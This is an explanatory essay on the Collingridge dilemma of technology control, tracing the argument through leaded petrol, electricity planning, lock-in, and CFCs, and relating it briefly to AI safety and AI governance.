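# The Collingridge Dilemma and Its Use in AI Safety and AI Governance

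## The dilemma as Collingridge stated it in 1980

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when to control a technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its social effects to know what to change. By the time they know the effects, other technologies, firms and habits have adjusted to it, a process Collingridge called entrenchment, and changing it has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Birmingham, called this the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Later writers named it after him.

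Writers on artificial intelligence cite the dilemma in both AI safety and AI governance. AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, for instance by making them do what their designers intend and keeping them open to correction. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that direct how developers build AI and how others use it. A safety researcher who waits until a dangerous system exists can study it directly but may have little time to fix it, while one who starts sooner has to guess what the system will be like. Legislators face much the same choice. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, point to predictive policing, credit scoring and automated welfare decisions as systems that are hard to change once institutions have built them into their routines.

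### Collingridge and technology assessment

Collingridge published from the late 1970s to the early 1990s in science and technology studies, the field that examines how technology and society shape each other. He used "social control" to mean more than control by the state. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), a critical review of his work, Genus and Stirling say he wanted to give people who usually have no say in decisions about technology more influence over its direction. They trace his thinking to the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom. He took from Popper the view that error is an unavoidable part of being human, and from Lindblom a preference for small steps, which the people affected can contest and adjust as they go.

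In the preface to his 1980 book, Collingridge asks whether we can control our technology, a question he counted among the "most pressing problems of our time". *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019) quotes him as saying that this means getting technology to do what we want while avoiding its "unwelcome consequences".

One established answer in the 1970s was technology assessment, which tried to work out a technology's likely effects in advance so that governments could decide rationally what to do about them. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, formal technology assessment rarely achieved that aim, and its practitioners drifted towards easier questions or merely completing procedures. Collingridge went further and thought the forecasts were impossible. He wrote that "the future development of the technology cannot be foreseen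 in any detail" because it depends on many unknown factors (p. 17, quoted in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt 2010). An assessor of a young technology therefore has to guess how it will develop before guessing what people will do with it.

The worry was older than Collingridge's book. Nordmann (2010), in *A forensics of wishing*, finds it in a 1963 essay by the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg, who observed that with technology, the time when one cannot yet ask questions merges into the time when one no longer can. Collingridge added an argument with separable parts, and cases drawn mainly from nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car.

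### The two conditions and the core sentence

The argument starts on page 16 with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that the technology has or will have such effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. The philosopher Marvin Croy, who gives the closest reading of the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), stresses that in Collingridge's view attempts at control seldom succeed because one or both conditions are often missing.

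Collingridge states the dilemma on page 19. He writes that controlling a technology is difficult, and "not rarely impossible". People can still control a technology in its early stages, but they cannot know enough then about the social harm it will do to justify intervening. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

An earlier passage, on page 11, is blunter: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". This rules out any foresight of the need for change, whereas the wording on page 19 allows that people may well know something, but not enough to *warrant* control. How much knowledge is enough depends on how burdensome they think control would be and on who has to make the case. Someone who thinks a modest suspicion of very grave harm justifies restrictions can therefore accept everything Collingridge wrote about the limits of prediction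 and still hold that early control can be warranted.

Liebert and Schmidt find that Collingridge's statement of the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and they criticize him for not being very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. They also object to his view that outsiders such as politicians control a technology, since researchers steer it too when they choose their aims.

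### The car in 1908 and the car today

Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the motor car. In 1908, as Croy retells the example, people could still change the design and use of cars fairly easily, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the changes in social life. Today these effects are well known, but the car is very hard to change. Collingridge called the 1908 problem the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and today's problem the "control horn".

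The parliamentary record of that year supports Collingridge's point about prediction but complicates his point about control. Hansard (1908), the official report of debates, shows that British members of Parliament were already worried about cars. On 13 July 1908, one member asked about the danger to health from dust and the cost of maintaining main roads, which had risen by as much as 60 per cent in some counties over six years. A week later, Harold Cox suggested keeping vehicles that could exceed fifteen miles an hour on the level off the public highway. On 28 July, a Mr Herbert proposed a minimum height from the ground for car bodies, so that they would raise less dust. These members foresaw harm from speed, dust and worn roads, but even a government that fully addressed those fears would have done little about leaded petrol.

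The minister who answered them, John Burns, would not say how much of the rise in road costs came from motor traffic. Even an effect already under way was hard to attribute to cars. He was "not sanguine" that the government could adopt the height rule. A few parliamentary answers are slight evidence, but they suggest that a technology can still be easy to redesign when it is already hard to get a ministry to adopt rules about it.

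The control horn also needs a qualification. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first" and clean them up afterwards, but it stresses that the cleanup does happen. Over forty years, the United States and other industrial democracies cut many environmental burdens after the technologies responsible had spread. This fits the description of late control as "costly and slow", but counts against reading the control horn as a claim that late control never works. The article considers catching up a success only where nature is forgiving, so that nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime.

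### Croy's two reconstructions

Collingridge repeatedly calls his problem a dilemma but never states it in the form of one. Croy does so twice, as a constructive dilemma: *p* or *q*; if *p* then *r*; if *q* then *s*; therefore *r* or *s*. Croy's first version is about the state a technology is in.

1. Either a technology is young and nobody knows what to change in it, or it is mature and change is expensive, difficult and slow.
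2. If it is young, control is not possible.
3. If it is mature, control is not feasible.
4. So control is either not possible or not feasible.

"Not possible" has a narrow meaning here. Engineers in 1908 could change a car in many ways, but they could not aim a change at a harm they were unaware of. The conclusion is also stronger than anything on page 19, where Collingridge says that control is difficult and often impossible, which leaves room for cases in which it works.

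Croy's second version is about what people try to do, and it is the more useful one for sorting out the replies.

1. People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they appear.
2. Early prediction fails, because such predictions are unreliable.
3. Reaction fails, because the technology has become rigid.
4. So the attempt fails, through unreliable prediction or through rigidity.

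The argument is valid, which means that anyone who believes control can succeed has to say which premise is false.

Bayesian decision theorists deny that early prediction must fail. They assign probabilities to the possible outcomes of each choice and pick the choice with the best expected result. Collingridge thought this hopeless for a young technology because decision-makers are deciding under ignorance, meaning they cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities.

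A less ambitious defence of prediction seems stronger. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does harm in familiar ways, such as burning fuel, using up materials or leaving waste, and that "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." By that reasoning, a chemist in 1908 could have worked out much of what came from one exhaust pipe, but it would have been harder to guess how many exhaust pipes there would be. The defence covers many environmental risks but gives little help where the harm depends on how people behave once they have the technology, which the article itself lists among the difficult types of risk.

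Collingridge gave up on prediction and argued that people could still respond successfully after problems appeared. Technologies become hard to change partly because of decisions people make about them, and people can make decisions whose mistakes are quick and cheap to find and undo. He called such decisions corrigible. If a technology has developed through corrigible decisions, controlling it late remains affordable even if nobody foresaw what would go wrong.

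Croy rejects the either-or premise at the start of the argument, which he calls "slipping between the horns". He argues that most technologies are neither wholly unpredictable nor understood only when it is too late, and that the reliability of predictions is a matter of degree. His example is the electric car. In 1990 nobody could predict all its consequences, but people could predict them far better than people in 1908 could predict those of the car. He adds that Collingridge offers no way to tell when a technology counts as new.

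Croy is surely right that knowledge comes by degrees, but that may not dispose of the dilemma, because change also becomes harder by degrees. The dilemma's force depends on whether there is a period when people know enough to act and can still do so easily. If the difficulty of change grows faster than knowledge does, the middle of a technology's life may be no better a time to act than the beginning or the end. Whether it does is an empirical question with different answers for different technologies, and no formal version of the argument can settle it.

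### What people take the dilemma to recommend

Many readers draw a policy from the dilemma, most often that governments should regulate early. Eguiluz and colleagues use it to argue against those who want to free AI from legal constraints. They warn that if lawmakers wait until the consequences are plain, AI will be too embedded in society for law to change it much. They present the European Union's AI Act as early enough to prevent harm and flexible enough to leave room for innovation, but they also note that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable. The parts of the Act closest to his thinking are probably the adaptive ones, such as the "regulatory sandboxes" in which developers test systems under official supervision and authorities can halt a trial that goes wrong.

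A reader who considers only the prediction horn can conclude the opposite, that a young technology should be left alone until its effects are clear. The United States government has already used AI's youth to argue for regulatory restraint. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, which Eguiluz and colleagues cite, warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage".

Collingridge's argument does not by itself justify either early rules or waiting. Arguing for early rules requires the further premise that unnecessary or misdirected rules do less harm than late ones, and arguing for waiting requires the premise that late control will still be good enough despite being expensive and slow. Either premise may be true of a particular technology, but each needs separate support from evidence about that technology.

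Others read the dilemma as a reason to give up hope of controlling technology. Liebert and Schmidt accept that it may imply pessimism about control and so support technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path regardless of what people want. They add that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and worked out ways to keep a technology controllable. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) is more hopeful, and says the dilemma can be escaped through regulation agile enough to follow new knowledge or through early prediction of the futures a technology might bring. Collingridge would have found the idea of agile regulation familiar, but he believed early prediction was not possible.

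Nordmann doubts that anyone should be looking for an escape from the dilemma. He argues that people act only in the present, and that searching for the right moment to shape a technology's future treats the future as something one can design. Societies can instead try something new, observe what happens, and keep adjusting, without appealing to what the future holds. This works as a criticism of technology assessment, which is how Nordmann offers it, but it does not apply to Collingridge, who wanted much the same thing. Nordmann acknowledges this in a note, where he says that Collingridge did not propose to get hold of the future through knowledge and had in mind a continuing control that keeps the problem from arising.

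Most of the 1980 book is about how to achieve that. The often-quoted sentence appears on page 19 of 200. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list from his work include keeping options open, choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from error, and making experts less dogmatic. They also include managing entrenchment, the subject of the third chapter, since remedying rigidity depends on knowing how a technology becomes rigid.

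## How a technology becomes hard to change

Collingridge gave several reasons why mature technologies are hard to change. The main one is entrenchment. The others are competition, the way planners guard against shortages, the scale of some technologies, and the dogmatism of experts.

### Entrenchment: lead in petrol

Collingridge wrote about entrenchment in a 1979 article, "The entrenchment of technology", a year before his book. Lead in petrol is a good case to study because McEvoy, a doctoral student in Collingridge's department, worked out the cost of removing it. McEvoy's thesis, *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (1979), which Collingridge supervised, examined what Britain would have to change to do without lead in petrol.

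Manufacturers added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking. Normally, a flame spreads smoothly from the spark plug through the compressed fuel and air. Knock happens when the fuel furthest from the plug overheats and explodes before the flame arrives, which wastes power and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane number measures its resistance to knock. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that small amounts of tetraethyl lead raised this number cheaply, and the additive went on sale in 1923.

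Engine designers then began to rely on leaded petrol. An engine with a higher compression ratio gets more work out of each litre of fuel, but it knocks more easily and so needs higher-octane petrol. McEvoy describes a feedback loop in which higher-octane petrol let designers raise the compression ratio, the new engines needed a still higher octane, and refiners supplied it by adding lead. Raising the ratio from 7 to 9.5 made an engine about 10 per cent more efficient and required about ten more octane numbers. By the 1970s most European cars needed petrol of 98 or 99 octane, whereas refineries normally produced petrol of 91 to 95 octane before adding lead. The dependence was still growing while people argued about the health risks. By McEvoy's sales figures, the high-octane grades (four-star and five-star) rose from about two-thirds of British petrol sales in 1972 to about four-fifths in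 1978.

Refiners had also adjusted to lead. It could bring many different blends up to the required octane, so they could vary their output without building extra equipment. Engine valve seats had come to depend on lead for lubrication, and tests showed that valves quickly wore through cast-iron seats on unleaded fuel.

### What removing the lead required

One way Britain could have removed lead from petrol altogether was for refiners to keep the octane up by other means. Existing cars could have kept running, but the refineries would have needed new plant, which took about five years to build, and an estimated 3 to 8 per cent more crude oil. Refiners would also have had to aim for a higher octane number, because leaded petrol usually performed better on the road than its octane number indicated. An engine that ran well on 98-octane leaded petrol might have needed 100 to 102 octane without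 lead.

The alternative was to redesign engines to run on lower-octane petrol, which refineries could make without much difficulty. A new car took about five years to reach production, and replacing the cars already on the road would take another seven or eight, so McEvoy estimated that the whole change would take thirteen years. The new engines would also burn more fuel.

McEvoy estimated that lead-free petrol of the existing quality would cost Britain at least $14 billion at 1976 prices. That figure assumes the worst case for crude oil, and McEvoy acknowledges that most of the cost data came from refiners and makers of the additive, the two groups with the most at stake. The figure also only partly measures entrenchment. More than nine-tenths of it is the yearly cost of extra oil and processing, summed over future years, and lead would have been a cheap source of octane even if nobody had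 designed anything around it. But engines that lead had made practical created the demand for so much octane.

McEvoy preferred to fit filters to car exhausts rather than remove lead from petrol. The filters would cost $322 million to $546 million and, in McEvoy's model of an average man, would lower blood lead by between half and just over three-quarters as much as lead-free petrol would. The oil companies, car makers and additive manufacturers all had reason to like a remedy that did not change the fuel.

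The choice had been much easier fifty years earlier. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes a one-day hearing in 1925 at which many experts warned about the health effects of leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. An alcohol additive that worked equally well was available, and experts judged it to be cleaner. New York State had banned the sale of leaded petrol after workers died making the lead additive. By Needleman and Gee's count, 50 to 70 years passed between Henderson's warning and the phase-outs in the United States and Europe.

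Henderson had foreseen both the harm and the entrenchment, so lead counts against the view that the effects of a young technology are always unforeseeable. The critics lacked proof in 1925, and for decades hardly anyone outside the industry did the research that might have supplied it. In 1979 McEvoy still described most of the evidence of harm from everyday exposure as barely circumstantial. That same year, as Sutton recounts, Herbert Needleman began publishing results from thousands of children's milk teeth. Children in areas with heavy traffic had lead levels up to five times higher than children in leafy suburbs, and the more exposed children had average IQ scores four points lower. By the time these results appeared, there were tens of millions of cars to deal with.

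### Competition

Entrenchment made it hard for the motor industry to give up lead, and competition gave each firm a reason not to try alone. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that competition between firms, countries or trading blocs narrows the range of options and makes influential people less critical. Once everyone assumes that a technology is the future, rivals compete to improve it instead of looking for alternatives.

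Leaded petrol came out of competition for car sales. General Motors was second to Ford and wanted to compete with a more powerful Cadillac, whose engine knocked badly. Later, any manufacturer that gave up high compression while its rivals kept it would have been at a disadvantage. McEvoy estimated that each octane number improved fuel economy by about 1 per cent, so without the six to eight numbers that lead supplied, that manufacturer's cars would have used roughly 6 to 8 per cent more fuel than its rivals'. A rule binding every manufacturer would have raised fuel use by the same amount, but no firm would have lost customers to another by obeying it.

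Firms sometimes ask for such rules themselves. Needleman and Gee give the example of the pottery manufacturer Josiah Wedgwood, who worried about lead poisoning in his factories and competition from less scrupulous employers. He asked the British government to extend the Factories Act of 1833 to the potteries, but other manufacturers opposed him, and legal controls on lead did not begin until 1867.

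Croy thinks racing ahead with an inflexible technology can be reasonable when time is short, and mentions the search for a cure for AIDS and the rush to be first in a market. These examples seem rather different, because everyone gains from an early cure, whereas much of the benefit of being first in a market goes to the winner, and the public is left with whatever technology won. Each competitor may have a good reason to hurry even when they would all do better to slow down.

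### The hedging circle

Collingridge used the name "hedging circle" for a trap he found in electricity planning. Power stations take years to build, so planners have to order them on the strength of a forecast. As Genus and Stirling describe the circle, it works roughly like this:

1. Planners worry more about running short of electricity than about having too much, so they make generous forecasts of demand, just in case.
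2. They order enough power stations to meet the forecast, and they order the kind they already have, which are large central ones.
3. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more electricity.
4. Demand rises towards the forecast, which now looks sensible, and planners make the next one in the same way.

Small differences in forecast growth add up over the time it takes to build a power station. Suppose planners expect demand to grow by 7 per cent a year when it would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent. Over ten years they will provide for demand to nearly double, though an increase of about 22 per cent would have been enough.

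The circle depends on the supply system having little variety. If the only way to get more electricity is to build another large station, a forecast that is too low could mean years of shortages, so ordering too many stations seems safer than ordering too few. Planners who could quickly add small plants or cut waste would have less reason to exaggerate demand. But planners judge these alternatives against the already generous forecast, which makes small plants and energy efficiency look risky. Genus and Stirling call this a fallacy and say that later experience has exposed it.

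A planner caught in the circle also has trouble discovering the mistake. Idle power stations would be a sign that the forecast was too high, but if people find uses for the extra electricity, nobody learns how much they would have used without it. This is probably also the weakest step in the circle, because consumers do not always use the extra supply. When they don't, a monopoly that can pass the cost of the idle stations on to its customers may carry on for years, while a company that has to bear the loss itself is more likely to revise its forecasts.

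### Scale

In 1980, and again in a 1992 book, Collingridge argued that some technologies are inflexible because of the way people build them. He looked for four features: a long lead time, large units, a high proportion of capital costs, and dependence on special infrastructure.

Long lead times, large units, high capital costs and special infrastructure each make mistakes harder to correct. With a long lead time, builders may start several more units before anyone finds out what is wrong with the first. Large units are usually few in number, which gives engineers less experience to learn from and makes each failure more serious. When most of the cost is capital, the owners have spent that money before the technology is in use, so they save little by closing it early. Special infrastructure is a further investment that may be useless for anything else.

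The same features can make a technology cheap to run once it is working. Genus and Stirling describe a trade-off between economies of scale in normal operation and severe diseconomies when a decision proves wrong, since the response is slow and the control cost (the cost of applying a remedy) is high. An investor who expects everything to go to plan will therefore tend to choose the large plant, while one who expects mistakes might accept a higher price per unit for something smaller.

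Collingridge applied this analysis to nuclear power, high-rise housing built from factory-made parts, large irrigation schemes in developing countries, and the American space shuttle. The shuttle program, for example, depended on a few large units. NASA had four orbiters when it lost *Challenger* in 1986, and it grounded the other three for more than two and a half years.

Although Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly, *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it among the successes of risk management. It reports zero projected radiation deaths from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. For the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, it reports about 35 deaths soon afterward and a projected 4,000 from cancer. By comparison, coal-fired power stations in the United States caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone.

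The article attributes the record partly to features Collingridge would have recognised as signs of large scale. Nuclear stations are relatively few, and technically competent organisations run them, so regulators can monitor them closely and operators can learn from one another's failures. Engineers can also build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone objects in principle to strict safety rules. The article concedes that disposal of high-level waste and diversion of material for weapons remain serious problems.

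This doesn't undermine Collingridge's objection to scale, which was about how slow and expensive it is for a society to reverse a decision to build such plants. But "control" can mean either making a technology safer or replacing it with something else, and having a few very large plants may make it easier to improve safety but harder to switch.

### Arthur's lock-in

Genus and Stirling compare entrenchment with lock-in, the more common term in writing on responsible innovation. The term comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, whose 1989 article "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" showed how a series of small accidents can lead a market to settle on one technology.

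Arthur's model has two competing technologies, A and B. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose whichever is worth more to them. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies also have increasing returns, meaning each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Pearson (2016) lists Arthur's four sources of increasing returns as scale (larger production lowers costs), learning (experience improves the product), adaptation (growing use makes later buyers more confident in it) and network effects (some products are more useful when other people have them too).

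In an example of the model with made-up numbers, someone who prefers A values it at 10 + 0.1*a* and values B at 8 + 0.1*b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology. This person will choose A unless B is ahead by more than 20 adopters. People who prefer B have the opposite values, and they switch to A once it is more than 20 ahead. Until one technology gets that far ahead, the gap goes up and down at random, like the difference between heads and tails in a long run of coin tosses. Sooner or later it is bound to pass 20. After that everyone chooses the leader, and the lead grows with every choice. Without increasing returns, each technology would keep about half the market.

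The technology that people settle on may be worse than the alternative. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adoption, and B is worth 4 at first but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone else, because A keeps improving while B stays at 4. If everyone had chosen B instead, it would have been worth 13 after thirty adoptions, the same as A after thirty, and with further adoptions it would have been worth more than A after the same number.

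Arthur's model makes the control horn more precise. In the example with two kinds of people, once A leads by 30, a subsidy of just over 1 is enough to get someone who prefers B to choose it. When A leads by 100, the subsidy has to be more than 8. The cost of changing course rises steadily with the lead, even though nobody has made a foolish decision or tried to block the alternative. The model also gives some support to the prediction horn. An observer who knew everybody's preferences exactly still could not predict which technology would win, because that depends on the order in which people arrive.

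The petrol car is a popular example. Johan Schot and his co-authors, quoted in Mereconomics' *breaking away from existing technological trajectories* (2016), say that in 1895 people considered it less promising than steam or electric cars. A series of circumstances then gave petrol a lead that nobody could overcome, "so the story goes". That phrase suggests some doubt about how well the history illustrates lock-in by chance. Leaded petrol is a weaker example still, because the choice of lead in the 1920s was hardly an accident. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil had close financial ties and together set up the company that made the additive, and Needleman and Gee say that alternatives such as ethanol were likely to be much less profitable.

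Arthur's basic model has no company promoting its own product, and it leaves out most of Collingridge's other obstacles. People adopt one small unit at a time, with no lead time and no special infrastructure to pay for. Nobody orders capacity based on a forecast, so there is no hedging circle. Competition in Arthur's model is between technologies A and B and ends when one of them wins, whereas Collingridge worried about what happens afterwards, when firms or countries that have all adopted the same technology compete to develop it further.

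The model also defines an inferior outcome by the technology's value to its adopters. A driver in 1970 might have found leaded petrol better than any alternative even as it harmed children living near the road. Collingridge was concerned with social harm of that kind, which can be a reason to change a technology even when all its users are satisfied. Later writers have widened the idea of lock-in, though not always to include social harm. Foxon (2002), in *Technological and institutional ‘lock-in’ as a barrier to sustainable innovation*, extends it to institutions and reviews its application to carbon-based energy systems.

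### Mature technologies that changed

The history of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, suggests that widespread use does not always make a technology hard to change. These chemicals, another of Midgley's inventions, were in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foams around the world when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and by 1996 industrial countries had stopped nearly all production.

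The argument over whether to act on CFCs took longer than the change itself. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats CFCs as one of several cases in which scientists discovered a new way for a familiar product to do harm. It says that in these cases honest scientific doubt gets mixed up with the arguments of people who have money at stake, and delay is likely. Once governments had agreed, CFCs were easier to replace than lead. For most purposes, chemists could find another fluid with the properties a refrigerator needs, although engineers often had to modify the equipment. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and some could expect to sell the substitutes. The treaty also bound competing producers at the same time and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a firm that stopped making CFCs had less reason to fear losing business to one that continued.

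The ozone problem was also easier to solve because the damage depended mainly on chemistry and very little on how people behaved. Keeping CFCs out of the air was enough, however people used their refrigerators.

Leaded petrol took longer to eliminate, but the American phase-out shows how governments can change an entrenched technology in stages. According to McEvoy, the Environmental Protection Agency's 1973 rules generally required petrol stations to offer a 91-octane lead-free grade from July 1974, and separately reduced the lead allowed in petrol as a whole. The lead-free grade was for new cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases and would have been ruined by lead. Older cars could continue to use leaded petrol until they wore out. The additive had benefited for decades from engines designed around it, but now a growing number of cars could not use it.

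The change was also easier for American refineries. They already turned about half of each barrel of crude oil into petrol, compared with a quarter or less in Europe, using the kind of equipment that European refiners would have had to buy. The additive was therefore less entrenched in America than in Europe, even though both had used it for decades. During part of the phase-out, American refineries that could cut lead use cheaply could also sell their spare permits to those that needed more time. Newell and Kerr (2003), in *Policy Induced Technology Adoption*, studied refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found evidence that this system encouraged more efficient decisions about when to install new equipment.

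On the day the agency published the final rules, the Ethyl Corporation, a leading maker of the additive, petitioned a federal court to set them aside. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people who want controls often lose the first round or two of such disputes, but their position tends to improve with time. As a technology spreads, it becomes harder to claim that its effects are too small to matter, and continuing research makes it easier to show that a remedy is practical and affordable. Growth therefore strengthens both the case for control and the interests opposed to it, which Collingridge's short statement of the dilemma does not mention.

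Nearly every country had phased out leaded petrol by 2012. Children's blood lead fell quickly as lead in the air declined, but Needleman and Gee report that concentrations in soils and sediments remain high.

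## Collingridge's answer: decisions that are easy to correct

Yandell Henderson foresaw in 1925 how entrenched leaded petrol would become, but Collingridge did not think a society could count on such foresight. He wanted people to choose technologies so that any mistake would be quick to find and cheap to undo.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Many theories of rational choice tell people to pick the option with the highest expected value. To find it, they multiply what an option would be worth under each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then add up the results. For an option *a* with *n* possible outcomes,

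EV(*a*) = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *p*₁ is the probability of the first outcome and *v*₁ is what *a* is worth if that outcome happens.

Suppose a fruit grower can pay 30 for complete protection against frost. A frost would destroy fruit worth 200, and according to weather records, a damaging frost occurs in one spring out of five. Leaving the crop unprotected has an expected cost of 0.2 × 200 = 40, so the grower should buy the protection.

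Decision theorists call this a decision under risk, because the grower knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. If the orchard is in a valley with no weather records, the grower faces a decision under uncertainty. The possible outcomes are still frost or no frost, but the grower has no reliable probabilities for them. The grower can work out that protection pays if the chance of frost is above 15 per cent, but has to judge whether it is. In a decision under ignorance, the grower doesn't know all the possible outcomes. If a blight that nobody has heard of is about to reach the valley, the grower may be right about frost and still lose the crop.

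SGR, a British organisation of scientists concerned with the social effects of their work, uses two groups of industrial chemicals, CFCs and PCBs, as examples of ignorance. When companies introduced them, scientists had not identified all the ways they might do harm. People can also be ignorant of what a technology will be used for. Sollie recalls in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* that Alexander Graham Bell designed the telephone for commerce and could not imagine anyone using it privately.

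Bayesian decision theorists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, so the grower can always supply one, even without weather records. They can also add "something else" to the list of outcomes. Collingridge's case against calculation is strongest here, because the grower would have to estimate how much fruit "something else" would destroy, and whether frost protection would reduce or increase the damage, without knowing what that outcome was.

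Collingridge's argument is weaker for some of the decisions he wrote about. Croy points out that Collingridge used "ignorance" in two senses. In formal decision theory, it means that people cannot know all the possible future states of the world. In his discussions of actual technologies, it meant that people cannot predict the consequences well enough to justify control. A planner who orders power stations knows that demand may turn out high or low, and lacks only a reliable probability for each. By the formal definition, this is a decision under uncertainty rather than ignorance, and a Bayesian can at least begin to analyse it.

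In his doctoral thesis, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making*, Collingridge (1979) also objected that the standard theories need far more facts than people usually have when they make real decisions. He thought the theories misrepresented what individuals value and failed to connect it satisfactorily with what a society values. The formula needs values as well as probabilities, and people who agree about the effects of cheap petrol may still disagree about how much a child's health is worth.

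Political pressure is another reason to distrust the calculations. Genus and Stirling describe how demands for a fully justified decision push people to suppress their doubts and combine them into a single probability. *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarises work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on resources, such as fisheries, whose sustainable level of use is uncertain. They argue that political pressure favours optimistic answers to the scientific questions, so fleets catch too much even where laws exist to restrain them. Even if a planner puts an honest range of estimates into the formula, a ministry may choose the most convenient one.

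Forecasts still have some value, but they are a poor basis for a large, irreversible investment. Collingridge therefore concluded that people should put their effort into being able to change course.

### Criticism instead of justification

Collingridge also had a philosophical reason for giving up the search for the best option. He thought nobody could ever justify a decision. He took this idea from Karl Popper, who argued that observations can never prove a scientific theory, however many agree with it, but that a single contrary result can refute it. In Popper's view, scientists make progress by proposing theories and trying hard to find their faults. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper reached this position after an earlier attempt to explain scientific progress in terms of justification failed, and he first extended it to other fields in *The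 Open Society and Its Enemies*.

Collingridge's thesis extended it to values. Anyone who tries to justify a value judgement has to appeal to another one, which also needs justifying. Only a fundamental value could end this regress, and Collingridge argued that none can exist. But he thought that people can test value judgements, because nearly all sets of them have factual consequences that may turn out to be false. For instance, a minister who believed that leaded petrol was good for the country would have had to reconsider on learning that it harmed children. Collingridge therefore preferred value judgements that were general and precise, since their errors are the easiest to find, and he measured their success by how much criticism they survived.

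The minister could reply that cheap fuel justified the loss of a few IQ points. Facts about children count against the petrol only for someone who already cares more about children's intelligence than about cheap fuel, so the test depends on a value that both sides accept. Collingridge seems to have assumed that there would be one. Genus and Stirling report that he expected disagreeing experts to reach agreement if someone could appeal successfully to their "background values". They add that people can dispute background values too, as later research in science and technology studies has stressed. The method will therefore work better on a question like lead poisoning, where hardly anyone defends the harm, than on one where people want different things from a technology.

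The thesis treats decisions the same way as values. A decision is rational if people expose it to criticism, whether or not it gives the best expected result. Much of that criticism can come only after the decision, so Collingridge emphasized monitoring, which he defined as scrutiny of a decision's real consequences "with the aim of finding error" (1980, p. 32). Croy thinks monitoring may be Collingridge's most important concept and distinguishes it from ordinary evaluation. Someone evaluating a new teaching program checks whether students learn what it is supposed to teach. Someone monitoring it would also look for unintended effects on students' privacy or on how much they cooperate.

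Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions comes from a difference between decisions and theories. Scientists can usually drop a refuted theory with little loss, but people often test a decision by building something, and if the decision was wrong they are left with what they built. Since any decision may be wrong, the thesis favors decisions that are easy to reverse and develops ways to measure reversibility. However, fallibilism implies only that every decision *may* be mistaken. How strongly to favor reversible decisions depends on how often mistakes happen and how serious they are, and Popper's philosophy offers no help with that.

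### What makes a decision easy to correct

Mistakes in a corrigible decision are quick and cheap to find and undo, and Collingridge's full definition adds that they do little damage meanwhile. AI safety researchers later applied the same word to machines that do not resist correction, but Collingridge was describing choices made by people. His definition involves four quantities:

- Monitoring cost is what people spend on looking for mistakes.
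- Error cost is the damage a mistake does until someone corrects it.
- Response time is how long it takes to correct the mistake.
- Control cost is what it costs to apply the remedy.

Leaded petrol did badly on all four. It caused decades of harm before researchers had good evidence of that harm, and there was no quick or cheap way to remove the lead afterwards.

Collingridge used several other terms for ease of correction. A system is controllable if the people in charge of it can respond to an error quickly and lose little performance meanwhile. A decision is flexible if it leaves many options open for later, and he warned that time is a "powerful closer of options". A technology is insensitive to error if people can discover and remedy a wrong choice quickly and the mistake will "make little difference to the final pay-off" (1980, p. 40). When nobody knows the control cost in advance,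 he advised choosing options with low fixed costs. For example, a firm that rents a machine by the month loses less if it changes its plans than a firm that has bought the machine.

On page 38 of his 1980 book, in a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge says that people usually have to pay for controllability and corrigibility with "high control costs", and that flexibility is similarly expensive. This seems to contradict what he wrote five pages earlier, where, according to Genus and Stirling, he defined control cost as the cost of applying a remedy and said that easily controlled decisions have a low one. The most likely explanation is that on page 38 he was thinking of what people pay to have a quick remedy available at all, for example by keeping spare equipment or buying in small quantities. To keep the two costs distinct, this advance payment can be called the price of flexibility.

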